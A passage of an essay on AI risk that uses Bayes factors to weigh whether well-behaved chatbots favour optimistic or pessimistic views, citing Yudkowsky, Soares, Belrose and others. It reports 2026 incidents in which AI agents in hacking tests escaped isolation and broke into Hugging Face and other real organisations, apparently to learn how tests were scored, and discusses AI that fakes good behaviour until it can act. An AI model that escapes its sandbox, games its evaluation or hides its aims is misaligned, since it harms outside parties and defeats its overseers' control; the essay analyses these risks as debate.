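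*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* gives the bluntest version of the pessimistic reply to Belrose and Pope, which is that people who get a sufficiently dangerous AI wrong die and have no chance to retrain it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on this difference between AI that people can still correct and AI that could defeat them. They argue that engineers can practise only on the weaker kind, but their methods must work the first time on the stronger. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, so its forecast is also about AI stronger than today's.

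A critical review of the book in Lawfare notes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on how quickly AGI may appear and develop, yet are confident that disaster would be "horribly straightforward". Yudkowsky had defended this combination in his 2008 chapter by arguing that a weak chess player cannot predict a stronger opponent's moves but can predict who will win. That is true, but chess players have watched strong players win many games, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. The book also came out nearly three years after ChatGPT, so it is not evidence of what Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw.

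### Putting a number on good behaviour

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the two readings. Suppose that AI in public use mostly behaves well for years before takeoff. The odds between the optimistic and the pessimistic view should then change by the factor

P(good behaviour | optimistic view) / P(good behaviour | pessimistic view).

If both views gave good behaviour a probability of 0.9, the Bayes factor is 1 and the behaviour favours neither view. If the optimistic view gave it 0.9 and the pessimistic view only 0.5, the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of the optimists. Someone who began undecided would then give the optimistic view a probability of 64 per cent, while someone who began 90 per cent pessimistic would still be 83 per cent pessimistic. Even in this second case, good behaviour should change few people's minds.

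Yudkowsky put the factor "in the vicinity of 1:1" for an AI that can plan like the con man. His remarks of 2006 and 2008 support a factor near 0.9 for an AI that has learned what its makers tried to teach it and is still weak. The tank story, in which a weak system fails under new conditions, supports a lower factor, as does MIRI's expectation that AI would not understand plain language until late. The genie and the broom are weaker evidence than Barnett suggests, because both represent machines that are powerful or generally intelligent.

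A probability of about 0.7 seems fair for the pessimistic writings before 2014. That gives a factor of 1.3, which would move an undecided person from 50 to 56 per cent. By September 2021, when Yudkowsky called the operators' approval his mainline expectation, 0.8 or 0.9 would be easier to defend.

A pessimist who first gives good behaviour a probability of 0.9 after seeing ChatGPT behave well is in a weaker position, because the same person might have chosen 0.2 if it had behaved badly. Choosing 0.9 also leaves only 0.1 for bad behaviour. If optimists gave bad behaviour 0.1 too, a wave of misbehaving AI would have been no evidence for pessimism. If pessimists had instead given it 0.5, the same wave would have favoured them by five to one. Pessimists therefore cannot consistently say that chatbots' good behaviour shows nothing and also count widespread misbehaviour by weak AI as confirmation.

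They could also decline to give a number, in the spirit of Byrnes's tritium comparison, but then they couldn't credit their theory with predicting good behaviour either.

### The break-ins of 2026

"Well-behaved" needs a large qualification after this summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, though all were supposed to be working in isolation. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported.

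According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), the Hugging Face attack was the main event that ended a period of optimism among AI researchers. Weeks before it became public, an OpenAI employee known as Roon ran a poll on whether models were more or less aligned than a year earlier, and the mood was still hopeful.

These incidents happened in tests of hacking, where developers want a model to break into things, and they are weak evidence of how chatbots treat ordinary customers. But the agents were supposed to stay inside the tests, and they went outside them to pursue the task they had been given.

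To a pessimist, this resembles the example of the smiles. An agent that pursues a high score behaves well while honest work is the best way to get one, and behaves differently when it gets tools, helpers and a way out. Training may even have encouraged the fault. Belrose expected training to weaken secret plans that don't improve a model's ratings, but finding out how a test works can greatly raise a model's score.

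The break-ins fit the con man analogy less well. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could only partly hide its actions to bide its time, but these agents acted while people could still catch and stop them. A pessimist could plausibly answer that they were too weak or too careless to plan that far ahead. But an agent that careless is probably not faking its good behaviour at other times, so that behaviour is better evidence about its goals than the con man's five-dollar bills are about his.

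Optimists can point out that OpenAI found and contained the agents, and that developers can now train against the fault. Belrose described this process of correction and never claimed that AI would make no mistakes. But the victim of the break-in was a real company outside OpenAI, and the optimists' argument gets weaker as the mistakes get bigger.

The earlier calculation treated good behaviour as a single outcome. Suppose the optimists' 0.9 splits into 0.6 for good behaviour without serious incidents and 0.3 for good behaviour with a few, while the pessimists' 0.7 splits into 0.2 and 0.5. Four years of helpful chatbots plus several break-ins would then favour the pessimists by 0.5 to 0.3, or about 1.7 to one, even though helpful chatbots alone favoured the optimists. These shares are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. The result depends heavily on whether each side expected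 a few serious failures among mostly good behaviour, which is unclear from Yudkowsky's remarks about childhood and pleased operators.

The attack on Hugging Face is a fairly good candidate for the kind of small early failure that Byrnes associated with a slow takeoff, and it happened while people could still switch the agents off.
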